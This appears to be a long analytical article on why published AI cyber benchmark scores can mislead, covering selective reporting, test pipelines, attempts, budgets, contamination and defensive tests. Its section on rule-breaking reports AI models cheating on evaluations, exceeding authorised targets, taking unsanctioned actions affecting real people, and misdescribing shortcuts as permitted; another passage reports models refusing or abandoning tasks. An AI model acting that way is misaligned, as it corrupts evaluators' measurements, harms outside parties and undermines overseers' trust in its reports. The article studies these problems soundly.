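Forty tasks is a realistic number for cyber tests (Cybench has 40 and ExploitBench 41). But the calculation probably overstates the effect, because it gives every task a 50% chance of success. Real tests contain some tasks that a model nearly always solves and others that it nearly always fails. If half the tasks have a 90% chance of success and half have 10%, the average is still 50%, but the standard error falls to 4.7 points and the expected best of ten scores falls to about 57%.

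Selection on this scale can't explain the largest gaps between models. It adds about five successes on 40 tasks, while on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 18 flaws in the standard runs and GPT-5.5 did so on one. Selection could explain more of a narrow lead. On CyberGym, at scores around 85%, the best of ten equal variants would gain up to 1.4 points from luck, which is most of the 1.8-point lead over Mythos 5 that OpenAI reported in June. There is no sign that OpenAI picked its score this way, but a single run isn't enough to show which of the two models is better.

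### Private testing on a chat leaderboard

The best-measured evidence that developers test privately and release selectively comes from outside cybersecurity. On the website Chatbot Arena, users type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a rating for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 providers.

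"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks AI models, had let a few developers test several private versions at once and publish only the one they preferred, without announcing this policy. It identified 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before launching Llama 4, and ten from Google in the same period. It found none from academic labs.

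To see how much a developer could gain from this practice, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four models from other companies or labs ranked between them on the leaderboard. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was well within the noise, but a developer could still have published the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

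The paper is less clear about how much a developer gains from many private versions. It gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place, and about 50 points from 20 in another. Singh and colleagues also couldn't see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they couldn't measure how much selection helped Llama 4. Most of them work at Cohere, which builds models that compete on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this.

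The study also concerns a chat leaderboard, where scores depend on what people like. Preference matters less in a cyber test because an exploit either works or doesn't, but a developer can still run the test several times and choose which score to publish. Singh and colleagues could count private model versions only because an outside website hosted the contests. Outsiders can't make a similar count when a developer runs a cyber test on its own computers. The paper therefore makes it reasonable to suspect that developers release cyber scores selectively, but it doesn't show that any have done so.

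CrowdStrike's *Benchmaxxing* (2026) goes further and asserts that published cyber results are likely to come from unusually strong runs, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. It also dismisses one success in ten attempts on an unlimited budget as "grade inflation", which is fair only for some readers. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (its pass@10). That figure is useful for assessing an attacker who can try ten times, but it would badly mislead a defender who has to deal with the consequences of each failure.

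### Should buyers treat silence as bad news?

Economists have argued that sellers will voluntarily disclose even unflattering results. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose a test gives scores from 0 to 100, all equally common, and every developer knows its own score. A developer can publish its score or keep quiet, but it can't lie.

If no developer published its score, buyers would assume each had the average, 50. Every developer above 50 would then benefit from publishing. Once those developers published, buyers would lower their assumption about the silent ones to 25, so those between 25 and 50 would publish too. The assumption would drop to 12.5, then to about 6, and so on until only the worst developer had no reason to publish. Buyers would then be right to assume that a silent developer had the lowest score.

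This chain depends on buyers knowing that a score exists. Suppose instead that half of all developers never ran the test, that their models are as good on average as the rest, and that buyers can't tell who ran it. The silent group then mixes untested models, which average 50, with hidden scores, which average about 21, so buyers value a silent developer at about 41. Any developer that scored below 41 gains by staying silent, and the process stops there.

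Buyers of cyber models usually don't know which results a developer has left out. If they know of a public benchmark such as CyberGym, they can ask why a score is missing, but they can't ask about an internal test or nine unpublished variants they have never heard of. A missing score also doesn't prove that a developer is hiding a bad result. OpenAI's current Daybreak page has no benchmark scores, but the company's system cards do. The blank for Gemini 4 on Anthropic's product page doesn't show whether Google scored badly or never ran the test.

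Anthropic's prospectus prompted the same kind of suspicion. It lacked full third-quarter accounts, and some commentators concluded that the company was hiding them. Mowshowitz replies that 26 days was too little time to prepare accounts to the required standard, and he expected them in the next version. Growth had slowed, so the sceptics were right that the news was disappointing, but they were probably wrong about why the accounts were missing. Missing cyber results are harder to notice than missing quarterly accounts, because nobody outside a developer knows how many tests it ran.

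Disclosure also has to be verifiable, or a weak developer could claim a high score. Outsiders can verify a score fairly well when the benchmark is public and anyone can buy the model. They were less able to do so for Mythos Preview, which few of them could use, although the academics behind ExploitBench did check Anthropic's transcripts. For an internal test, readers usually have only the developer's description. Ulurmak and Kurban argue that a system card is authoritative about the procedure a developer says it followed, but isn't independent evidence of how the model compares with others on safety.

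The argument also assumes that a high score is always good news for the seller, which is a problem in cybersecurity. After the June export controls, a developer might keep quiet about a very strong model. It might also withhold details to avoid helping attackers, since CrowdStrike warns that public test questions can show adversaries which weaknesses defenders are watching. A buyer therefore has good reason to ask the developer for a missing result, but can't tell from its absence alone whether it is bad.

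### What holds exaggeration back

Reputation matters most to sellers that need repeat customers. A large customer that bought a model for its cyber scores and found it useless could cancel, and Anthropic has thousands of large customers. But exaggeration also hurts competitors. Newport responded to the Mythos announcement by recommending that people discount almost everything AI companies claim until someone verifies it independently. If enough buyers agree, a developer gains little by reporting its results carefully.

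Anthropic's legal form may also help a little. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, and a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company can elect most of its directors. But according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Neither arrangement controls how a chart is worded. Legal penalties for false claims also provide some restraint.

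Rivals have both the skill and the motive to repeat a test. Singh and colleagues, for example, began to investigate after noticing that the leaderboard showed their own model to users less often than its competitors. Rivals can do much less when they have no access to the model. The retirement of older models, which Rijo lists among the risks for customers, also limits rivals, because nobody outside the company can retest a model after its developer has switched it off.

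Customers can run trials on their own systems, and these trials are harder for a seller to game than a public benchmark. For example, Anthropic states in its prospectus that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and a company that used both can check this against its own bills. It would be harder for that company to check whether a model finds more zero-days, because it doesn't know how many there are to find. And if customers keep their trial results to themselves, later buyers can't learn from them.

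The previous section's examples show that none of this stops every misleading claim, but developers do publish results that hurt them. OpenAI published its August scores for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and Anthropic published caveats about its Firefox test, though a company that wanted only to impress buyers would have had little reason to do either.

### The critics have products too

Doubts about developers' claims often come from companies with interests of their own. AISLE, VulnCheck, Simbian, XBOW and CrowdStrike all sell security products. The last column of the table describes a conclusion that would be good for each firm's business, inferred from what the firm sells.

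| Firm | What it sells | A conclusion that would help it |
|---|---|---|
| AISLE | A system that finds and fixes software flaws | The system around a model matters more than the model |
| VulnCheck | Data on vulnerabilities and how attackers use them | Long lists of new flaws need expert sorting |
| Simbian | AI agents for security teams | Skill at attack doesn't guarantee skill at defence |
| XBOW | Automated penetration testing | A model needs a good testing platform around it |
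| CrowdStrike | Software that detects and stops attacks | Public benchmarks miss what defenders need |

CrowdStrike is a Glasswing partner and has Claude in its own platform, so it gains from the reputation of Anthropic's models. It also has an interest in promoting its own product. *Benchmaxxing* criticises public benchmarks for not measuring the ability to stop breaches, describes CrowdStrike's private evaluations as exceptionally difficult, and ends with an invitation to try the company's product for free. Several of its criticisms are reasonable, but readers can't inspect the private tests it offers as the better method.

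Critics' claims can also look more independent than they are. Newport cites the chief executive of the AI company Hugging Face and the researcher Stanislav Fort as separate sources for the claim that small, cheap models could match Mythos. A reader pointed out under his post that both were describing the same experiment by the security vendor AISLE, which had shown the models the faulty code directly.

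## How far can testing choices move a score?

AISLE made its test easier by showing the models the faulty code. Every published score depends on such choices, and many are harder to spot because they are in a settings file or grading script.

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) measured how much such choices matter. They audited eight public cybersecurity benchmarks, with 48,662 questions in total, and ran ten models on each: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general models whose weights anyone can download, and four specialised cybersecurity models.

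### From a question to a score

The audit treats a score as the output of five stages. The test's builders collect questions and correct answers (the dataset, D). They put each question into a prompt (P), and the model responds under settings such as a length limit (inference, I). A program then extracts the answer from the response and marks it (E), and a final rule combines the marks (aggregation, A). The score of a model m is therefore

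S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

The model is involved only in the third stage, but a mistake at any stage changes S. Berriche and colleagues found 15 "failure modes", recurring features of a test that can change a score even when the model stays the same. Every benchmark they examined had at least two.

One of the largest errors came from RedSage-Bench's stop sequence, a piece of text that makes the software end a model's response as soon as the model produces it. RedSage-Bench used a line break, which works for a model that replies with a single letter. But Qwen3.6, one of the downloadable models, writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the software cut it off at the first line break and the grader received nothing. When Berriche and colleagues let the model finish, gave it enough room to reason, and removed the reasoning before grading, its score rose by 85.9 percentage points.

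GPT-5.4 had a similar problem on SecEval, which allows only five tokens per answer. The Microsoft service that ran the model rejects any limit below 16, so every request failed and the grader searched the error messages for answer letters. It found a few by accident, which gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

Other errors inflate a model's score. In one CTI-Bench task, the grader could read only two of 1,000 responses from Google's Gemma-4. Both were correct, and because the scoring rule ignored unreadable responses, Gemma-4 scored 100%. If the other 998 count as wrong, it scores 0.2%. With better prompts and answer extraction, it scored 70.9%.

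Some testing choices have no correct option, such as how to score a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. A tester can read the letter the model writes or compare the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. On RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 beats Gemma-4 85.9% to 45.7% with the first method but loses 59.2% to 86.6% with the second. Both methods are legitimate, so a company selling either model could advertise a win.

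Some of the answer keys were also wrong. Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 questions where most models disagreed with the key, and an automated checker with a search tool examined 998 of them. It found 238 wrong keys, which is 23.8% of the questions it checked but only about half a percent of all the questions in the audit.

To see whether these problems affect comparisons, Berriche and colleagues reran all ten models in a common harness. They kept the same questions and standardised nine settings, including the prompt format, length limit and scoring rule, where the benchmark allowed it. Every model except GPT-5.4 moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. On MMLU-CS, a set of 100 computer security questions, all four specialist models fell by three to seven places. The old and new rankings on that benchmark had a correlation of −0.47, where 1 means the same order and −1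 the reverse.

The choice of questions doesn't explain these shifts. When Berriche and colleagues resampled the questions 5,000 times, each shift of three or more ranks kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. But they didn't measure how much a model's score changes when it answers the same questions again, and they acknowledge that other testers could justify different standard settings.

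The headline figures are also extreme cases, so the audit is good evidence that a score can be badly wrong but weaker evidence that a typical score is. The stop sequence and the five-token limit each ruined the score of one model out of ten. For the models affected by the choice of answer extractor, the median change was 1.3 points.

More importantly for cybersecurity claims, all eight benchmarks in the audit are question-and-answer tests, so no model had to break into anything. Exploit tests avoid some of these problems because they can check for an exact match with a secret string, and it would be a mistake to subtract 85.9 points from a developer's ExploitBench result. But to test a hacking agent, the tester has to make many more decisions about tools, time, money, hints and the target's defences.

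### The same exploits, counted three ways

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) shows how several of these decisions affect a score. The benchmark has 898 real flaws that maintainers have fixed: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours and one attempt to turn the input into an exploit that runs code and retrieves a secret string.

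Those hints are generous, though less so than in ExploitBench, where the models also saw the patch. For the main results, Wang and colleagues turned off the usual defences in the target software. They also accessed the models through programmes for vetted security researchers, without the filters that normally block hacking requests.

An agent can retrieve the secret (the "flag") through a different flaw from the one in the task. Wang and colleagues count this as a captured flag but not as a success. The table shows both counts, and how many successes remained when the researchers repeated those tasks with standard defences switched on.

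| Model | Success by the intended flaw | Secret retrieved by any route | Success with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

Mythos Preview is first in every column, but the size of its lead varies. It has more than ten times as many successes as Opus 4.6 by the intended route, and about six times as many by any route. Its lead over GPT-5.5 shrinks from 37 tasks to 16 when any route counts. With defences on, the lead grows again, and Mythos Preview has more than twice as many successes as GPT-5.5. Lower in the ranking, GLM-5.1 and Opus 4.7 swap places depending on the column.

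An attacker doesn't care which flaw gets them in, so 226 is the better measure of danger. A maintainer who wants to know how serious one particular bug is needs the stricter count of 157. Cheng and colleagues gave both figures in Anthropic's account of the results.

The stricter figure depends on an AI agent that reads a record of each run and decides whether the exploit used the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues checked two such judges against human experts on 58 exploits. The judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time. The one built on Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly accepted two of the 28 exploits that used another flaw, and it was the only judge for the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 runs. If it made this mistake at the same rate in those runs, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes belong only in the second column, too few to affect the comparison much.

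The defences, which are designed to make exploits fail, probably caused most of the fall from 157 to 45. But Wang and colleagues repeated only the tasks that a model had already solved, and a model that solves a task half the time would fail half of its repeat attempts even without the defences. The 45 is therefore a cautious estimate of what Mythos Preview can do against protected software, and the fall somewhat overstates the effect of the defences.

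The models also used different harnesses. Wang and colleagues ran each one in a coding tool that its developer recommends, such as Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's (GLM-5.1, from another company, also ran in Claude Code). This resembles how customers use the models, but the table therefore compares combinations of model and software. Mythos Preview also had an extra file of instructions, which Cheng and colleagues leave out when they write that all models ran with identical prompts. Nobody has published a run without the file, so it is unclear whether it made a difference.

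Scores from different testers are even less comparable. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 solved 13.4% of the 898 tasks by the intended route, or 23.4% by any route. In its June announcement, OpenAI reported 25.95% for the same model, which works out at 233 tasks and matches neither count. A longer time limit, extra attempts or a better harness could each produce such a gap. A buyer who compared OpenAI's figure with the 17.5% that Wang and colleagues found for Mythos Preview would conclude that GPT-5.5 was better at writing exploits, but the one study that tested both models in the same way found that Mythos Preview was better.

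### When the clock or the money runs out

Wang and colleagues also gave two models six hours per task instead of two. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes in the first half hour and then made almost no progress, while Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well past two hours. The gap between the models therefore depends on the time limit, and the two-hour results understate it.

Testers often set the limit in tokens rather than hours because tokens determine the cost. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular describe the results of raising their usual limits. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. More spending therefore raised the score, but each further gain cost twice as much as the one before.

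An average AISI run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60, which is little money for a serious attacker. Large token budgets become expensive mainly because evaluators have to repeat many tasks many times.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI measures a task's length by estimating how long it would take a human expert. The best models had a horizon of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million, so a developer could accurately publish either figure for the same model.

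The longer horizon is also less certain. AISI's earlier analysis, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gives the longest task in the suite as 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more, so 14 hours is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks. The earlier analysis also explains why AISI keeps a low limit for some purposes. The limit lets AISI compare this year's models with older ones, and without it the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

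Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a large token budget tends to widen their lead over older ones, which helps a developer that wants to advertise progress. A large or small budget is defensible if the report states it, but AISI notes that testers don't yet consistently state theirs.

Accounting for cost can also change which model looks better. Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. This can be calculated from Wang and colleagues' estimates of the average cost per ExploitGym task, which cover every model except Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 cost about $34.55 per task across 898 tasks and succeeded on 120, which comes to about $259 per success. Opus 4.6 comes to about $1,300. The newer Opus 4.7 solved fewer than half as many tasks as Opus 4.6, but its cost per success is about $436 because it gave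 up early on most tasks and spent little on them. An attacker with a fixed budget and a long list of flaws might therefore prefer Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.6, despite its lower score.

### How many attempts?

A model that fails a task once may succeed on another attempt, so the number of attempts matters as much as the length of each one. By the pass@k formula, a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts, 41% in five and 65% in ten (1 − 0.9^10). In a chart that doesn't state the number of attempts, this model with ten attempts would appear to beat a rival that succeeds 60% of the time but had only one.

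The formula applies to a single task and gives wrong results when applied to a benchmark average. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in SRE-Bench in one attempt. If Sol had a 55.9% chance on every task, it would solve about 96% of them within four attempts. It actually solved 68.7%, because it kept failing the same hard tasks. GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0% with one attempt to 99.2% with four on the same test. Astra's lead was about 32 points with one attempt and 31 with four, so in this case the extra attempts raised both scores but barely changed the gap between them.

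Two models with the same average score can also gain very different amounts from extra attempts. With ten attempts per task, a model that has a 10% chance of solving each task on any attempt will score about 65%, while a model that always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest will stay at 10%. Publishing both pass@1 and pass@k would let readers tell them apart.

Some testers also vary the set-up and report the best result. OpenAI notes under its Astra results that each score is the maximum at any effort setting, which controls how long the model thinks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the success rate with whichever harness worked best. Both companies disclose this, and it makes sense for finding the most a model can do, since an attacker would also look for the best set-up. But the highest of several scores also reflects some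 luck, as with the ten equal variants in the previous section, so a customer who uses one setting and one harness should expect a little less.

### Three successes in ten

Long tests are expensive, so testers often run them only a few times. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts.

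Three successes in ten don't establish that the model's true success rate is 30%. A standard way to work out which rates are compatible with a result is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), the interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, the interval for its true success rate is about 11% to 60%. For a model that succeeds in two of ten, it is about 6% to 51%. These intervals mostly overlap, so the results wouldn't show which model was better. To have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 30% from one of 20%, a tester would need about 290 runs of each model.

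Larger gaps can also be misleading. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. If two equally good models had nine successes between them in ten attempts each, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 37% of the time.

AISI's reports contain better evidence than the count of completed attacks. In the April tests, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. These averages include progress made in failed attempts, which a pass-or-fail score leaves out. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", that no model had completed before.

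ExploitGym has the opposite design, giving each model one attempt at each of hundreds of tasks, and its main comparison is much more reliable. Mythos Preview solved 66 tasks that GPT-5.5 didn't, and GPT-5.5 solved 29 that Mythos Preview didn't. If the models were equally good, a split that uneven would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times, so luck is a poor explanation for Mythos Preview's lead on this test. The extra instruction file might explain part of it.

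Small differences in score are meaningless even on ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In September, OpenAI listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 30.4% and its own GPT-5.6 Sol at 30.3%, a difference of about one task.

The tests that developers build to keep ahead of the models can be much smaller. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included some of the flaws in ExploitBench, so it made a private version from 20 recent V8 flaws. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. A gap that wide is unlikely to be luck, but in a test this small, a few unusually easy or hard flaws could move either score by many points.

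### When a model breaks the rules of the test

A model sometimes reaches a test's goal in a way the rules forbid. The tester then has to decide whether to count that run as a success, count it as a failure or exclude it.

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked for cheating attempted it in some cyber tests. AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or that the rules explicitly prohibit. The term doesn't imply intent to deceive. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* adds that each model had 475 runs.

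| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Many of these attempts may have failed. Even if all of them had succeeded and AISI had counted them, the detected cheating would have added at most 14.1 points to GPT-5.4's success rate and 7.8 points to Mythos Preview's. AISI didn't count them. Its staff read the transcripts behind all its published capability results, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating remains in the scores. However, the automated monitor that produced the cheating rates may have missed some cases.

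AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often, and thinks the details of a model's training matter more. The measured rate also depends on the test. OpenAI built an evaluation to test whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when the task is very difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, roughly four times the rate AISI found for the same model. Astra did so in none. The two organisations used different tasks and definitions, so neither figure shows how often Sol breaks rules in general.

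The effect on a score can be far larger than AISI's percentages. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated those runs.

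| How METR treated the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The estimate in the bottom row is at least 24 times the one in the top row, though both come from the same runs of the same model. The first method can be too harsh, since a model that took a shortcut might have managed the task without it. The last gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving out the runs with shortcuts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which determine a long horizon.

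METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The tasks were ordinary software work, so the 24-fold range doesn't apply to cyber scores. But scores could also vary widely on any test where a few long tasks decide the result, and developers now use long tasks to distinguish between their best models.

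A published score should therefore come with the number of rule-breaking runs and the rule for counting them. Asking the model can't replace this count, because AISI found that models often didn't acknowledge what they had done, and when they did, they often described it as permitted. The problem also goes beyond scoring. In August, AISI reported that agents had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a single challenge.

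### Scores that are too low

Most of the choices discussed so far can inflate a score, but testers also underestimate models. The simplest cause is refusals. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 declined 23 on safety grounds, even though Wang and colleagues had arranged for the external filters to be off. Each refusal counts as a failure, even if the model could have written the exploit.

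With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5's result fell from 120 successes to none. In 88.2% of cases, the filters stopped the agent before it used any tools. Both results are correct, but the first applies to a vetted researcher or a criminal who defeats the filters, while the second applies to an ordinary customer. Likewise, Astra's 42.4% on ExploitGym comes from a version without production safeguards, while the version OpenAI launched refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits.

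A model can also give up too soon. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently stopped early after concluding that a flaw was impossible to exploit. They may have been right in some cases, since Wang and colleagues don't know how many of the 898 flaws are exploitable. All the models together, including the six-hour runs, solved 239. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17.5% of the full set but 66% of those 239, so a low percentage on this benchmark doesn't mean that a model fails on most of the exploitable flaws.

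A weak harness has a similar effect. AISI uses a simple harness to measure time horizons and states that both the harness and the token limit lead it to underestimate what the models can do. Wang and colleagues gave their agents no specialised tools for writing exploits, which a professional attacker would have. Some of the advantage that security firms claim for their own harnesses may therefore be real, and a developer that honestly reports a score from a plain harness can still understate its model's ability.

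Underestimates matter most when a developer uses a test to decide whether a model is safe to release. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a danger threshold that it would have appeared unable to reach in the smaller test. A result can also become an underestimate within weeks if the model is updated. The version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April never completed "Cooling Tower", but a newer version sold under the same name completed it in three of ten attempts.

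## Does a high score predict usefulness to a company's defenders?

Even an accurate score helps a buyer only if the test resembles the buyer's work. A company's security team reads alerts from monitoring software, searches logs for signs of an intruder, and decides which of many known flaws to patch first without breaking anything, but it rarely writes exploits.

Published tests mostly measure offensive skill rather than usefulness to defenders. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that most measure how well a model builds exploits. GreyNoise, which sells information about attackers' activity on the internet, made a similar complaint in November 2026 when it launched its own defensive tests. In its 145 problems, models either write rules that detect malicious traffic or files, or reconstruct an attack from recorded evidence.

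The attacks in the tests may also differ from those a company faces. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) points out that real attacks are much simpler than most capture-the-flag tasks, and that opportunistic criminals don't need zero-days while years-old flaws still work. Ynetnews' *AI finds vulnerabilities faster* describes a report by the security company Echo, which found that most exploited vulnerabilities were already known and often fixable. A company that already has many unpatched flaws may gain little from a model that finds more.

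### Has the model seen the answers?

Many tests use old flaws in open-source software, so the answers may be in a model's training data. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 20% of the tasks and can solve half of the other 80%. It would score 60%. On equally hard flaws in a company's private code, where it has no memorized answers, it would score 50%.

A milder problem is that a model may have read years of public discussion about V8 or the Linux kernel, even if it has never seen the particular flaw being tested. Little or nothing public has been written about the inside of a bank's payment system, so a high score may overstate how much the model would help the bank's defenders.

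GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench but 39.0% on OpenAI's small private version. This gap is the best recent evidence of contamination in a cyber test. Remembered answers could explain part of the drop, but the private version's newer flaws may also be harder. To separate these causes, a tester would need two equally hard sets of flaws, one from before the end of the model's training data and one from after.

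A low score on a private test does not by itself show that a model's higher scores elsewhere came from having trained on the test material. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) reports results on 100 private websites and web services that no model can have trained on. The best model, Claude Opus 5, solved 22. But the agents got no source code or hints and had to prove four stages of each attack, so the test would be hard even for a model that had earned high scores elsewhere without seeing the material in training. BB Arena also sells similar exercises as training data for AI.

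Testers can reduce the risk by hiding their questions. Irregular keeps *CyScenarioBench* private for this reason, and CrowdStrike regularly changes its test questions and separates the staff who write them from those who build its systems. When questions are hidden, outsiders have to trust the tester's description of the test's contents.

### Looking for an intruder in the logs

In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) tested models on threat hunting, which means searching a company's records for an attack that nobody has noticed yet. They built the test for Simbian, which sells AI agents for security teams. The model receives a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records containing traces of real, recorded attacks. It must query the database and flag the exact times of the malicious events, with no hints about where to look.

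Simbian sorts the evidence by tactic, meaning the attacker's goal at that point, such as stealing passwords. To pass, a model must find at least half of the evidence for every tactic. According to Black Hat MEA, Simbian tested 11 models in more than 880 runs covering 105 attack procedures, and none passed. Simbian reports that the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found an average of 46% of the evidence per tactic.

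The preprint, which covers five models, gives a much lower figure for Opus 4.6, which correctly flagged only 3.8% of malicious events. Both figures can be right because they measure different things. Suppose one tactic leaves 10 log events and another leaves 990, and a model flags 9 of the first and 29 of the second. It has found 38 of 1,000 events, or 3.8%, but its average per tactic is 46%, because both tactics count equally. The higher figure is more relevant to a defender who needs one clue from each stage of an attack, and the lower one to a team that has to identify everything the intruder touched.

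Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on Cybench, so a high attack score didn't guarantee success at this job. But it also solved more ExploitGym tasks than Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the models it beat here, so the test doesn't show that attack scores put models in the wrong order. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models* reports that Opus 4.6 found three times as many flags as Gemini 3 Flash at 100 times the cost.

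Simbian chose the pass mark, and in the headline of its press release it blamed the failures on the lack of "a Sophisticated Harness", which is roughly what it sells. The test is also harder than defenders' work at most companies, which normally run detection rules over their logs before anyone searches by hand.

A newer test, *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026), covers later models and includes both attack and defence, with results for 28 models on 1,294 challenges. Yang and Karbasi work for Cisco, which sells network and security products and is a Glasswing partner. *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the benchmark, lists the leading scores.

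| Type of work | Size of the test | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | 850 tasks | GPT-6 Cyber | 78.9% |
| Exploiting live systems | 229 tasks | GPT-6 Cyber | 86.9% |
| Investigating intrusions | 37 scenarios with 325 questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.6% |
| Patching real flaws | 178 tasks | Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.7% |

The best attacker therefore leads neither defensive category. On questions about threat hunting in Windows data, the part closest to Simbian's test, the best systems got 64.3% right. That is higher than Simbian's 46% and may reflect progress since April, but the two results aren't comparable because the questions specify what to look for.

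Ten of the 28 models have no attack results, in eight cases because the provider refused the tasks or doesn't offer the model for them. Those ten have seven of the eight best defence scores, so a buyer who chose from the attack rankings would miss most of the models that are best at defence. The ten aren't necessarily bad at hacking, since safeguards may be blocking skills they have. But the attack score of a model on general sale can be a poor guide to its defensive ability. Even in a benchmark designed to cover both attack and defence, 83% of the challenges are attacks.

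### Safe code that looks dangerous

Defenders also need a model to recognise when nothing is wrong. In September 2026, AWS's *The state of AI for security* introduced the Deception Benchmark, which has 14,822 code samples, 9,695 of which count towards the score. About half contain a real vulnerability, and the rest look dangerous but are safe.

For example, a web page may take text from a visitor and use it in a database search. This is a classic way for attackers to insert their own commands, but the code is safe if it passes the text to the database strictly as data. In 2,707 of the scored samples, the answer depends on the code's surroundings. The code is identical across versions, but in one version a network rule blocks the attack.

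AWS tested 12 models, including Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite. When AWS asked whether a code sample was vulnerable, the models caught nearly every real flaw but flagged between 41% and 99% of the safe samples. When it required proof of an exploit, false alarms fell, but the models missed more real flaws. No model got both error rates below 10%, which AWS considers the minimum standard for production use.

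Four of the models were also tested on ExploitGym, so their attack and defence results can be compared. The AWS figures here are for the prompt that requires proof.

| Model | ExploitGym successes | Safe code flagged | Real flaws missed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 63.6% | 12.4% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 10.1% | 33.6% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 42.7% | 7.0% | 75.8% |
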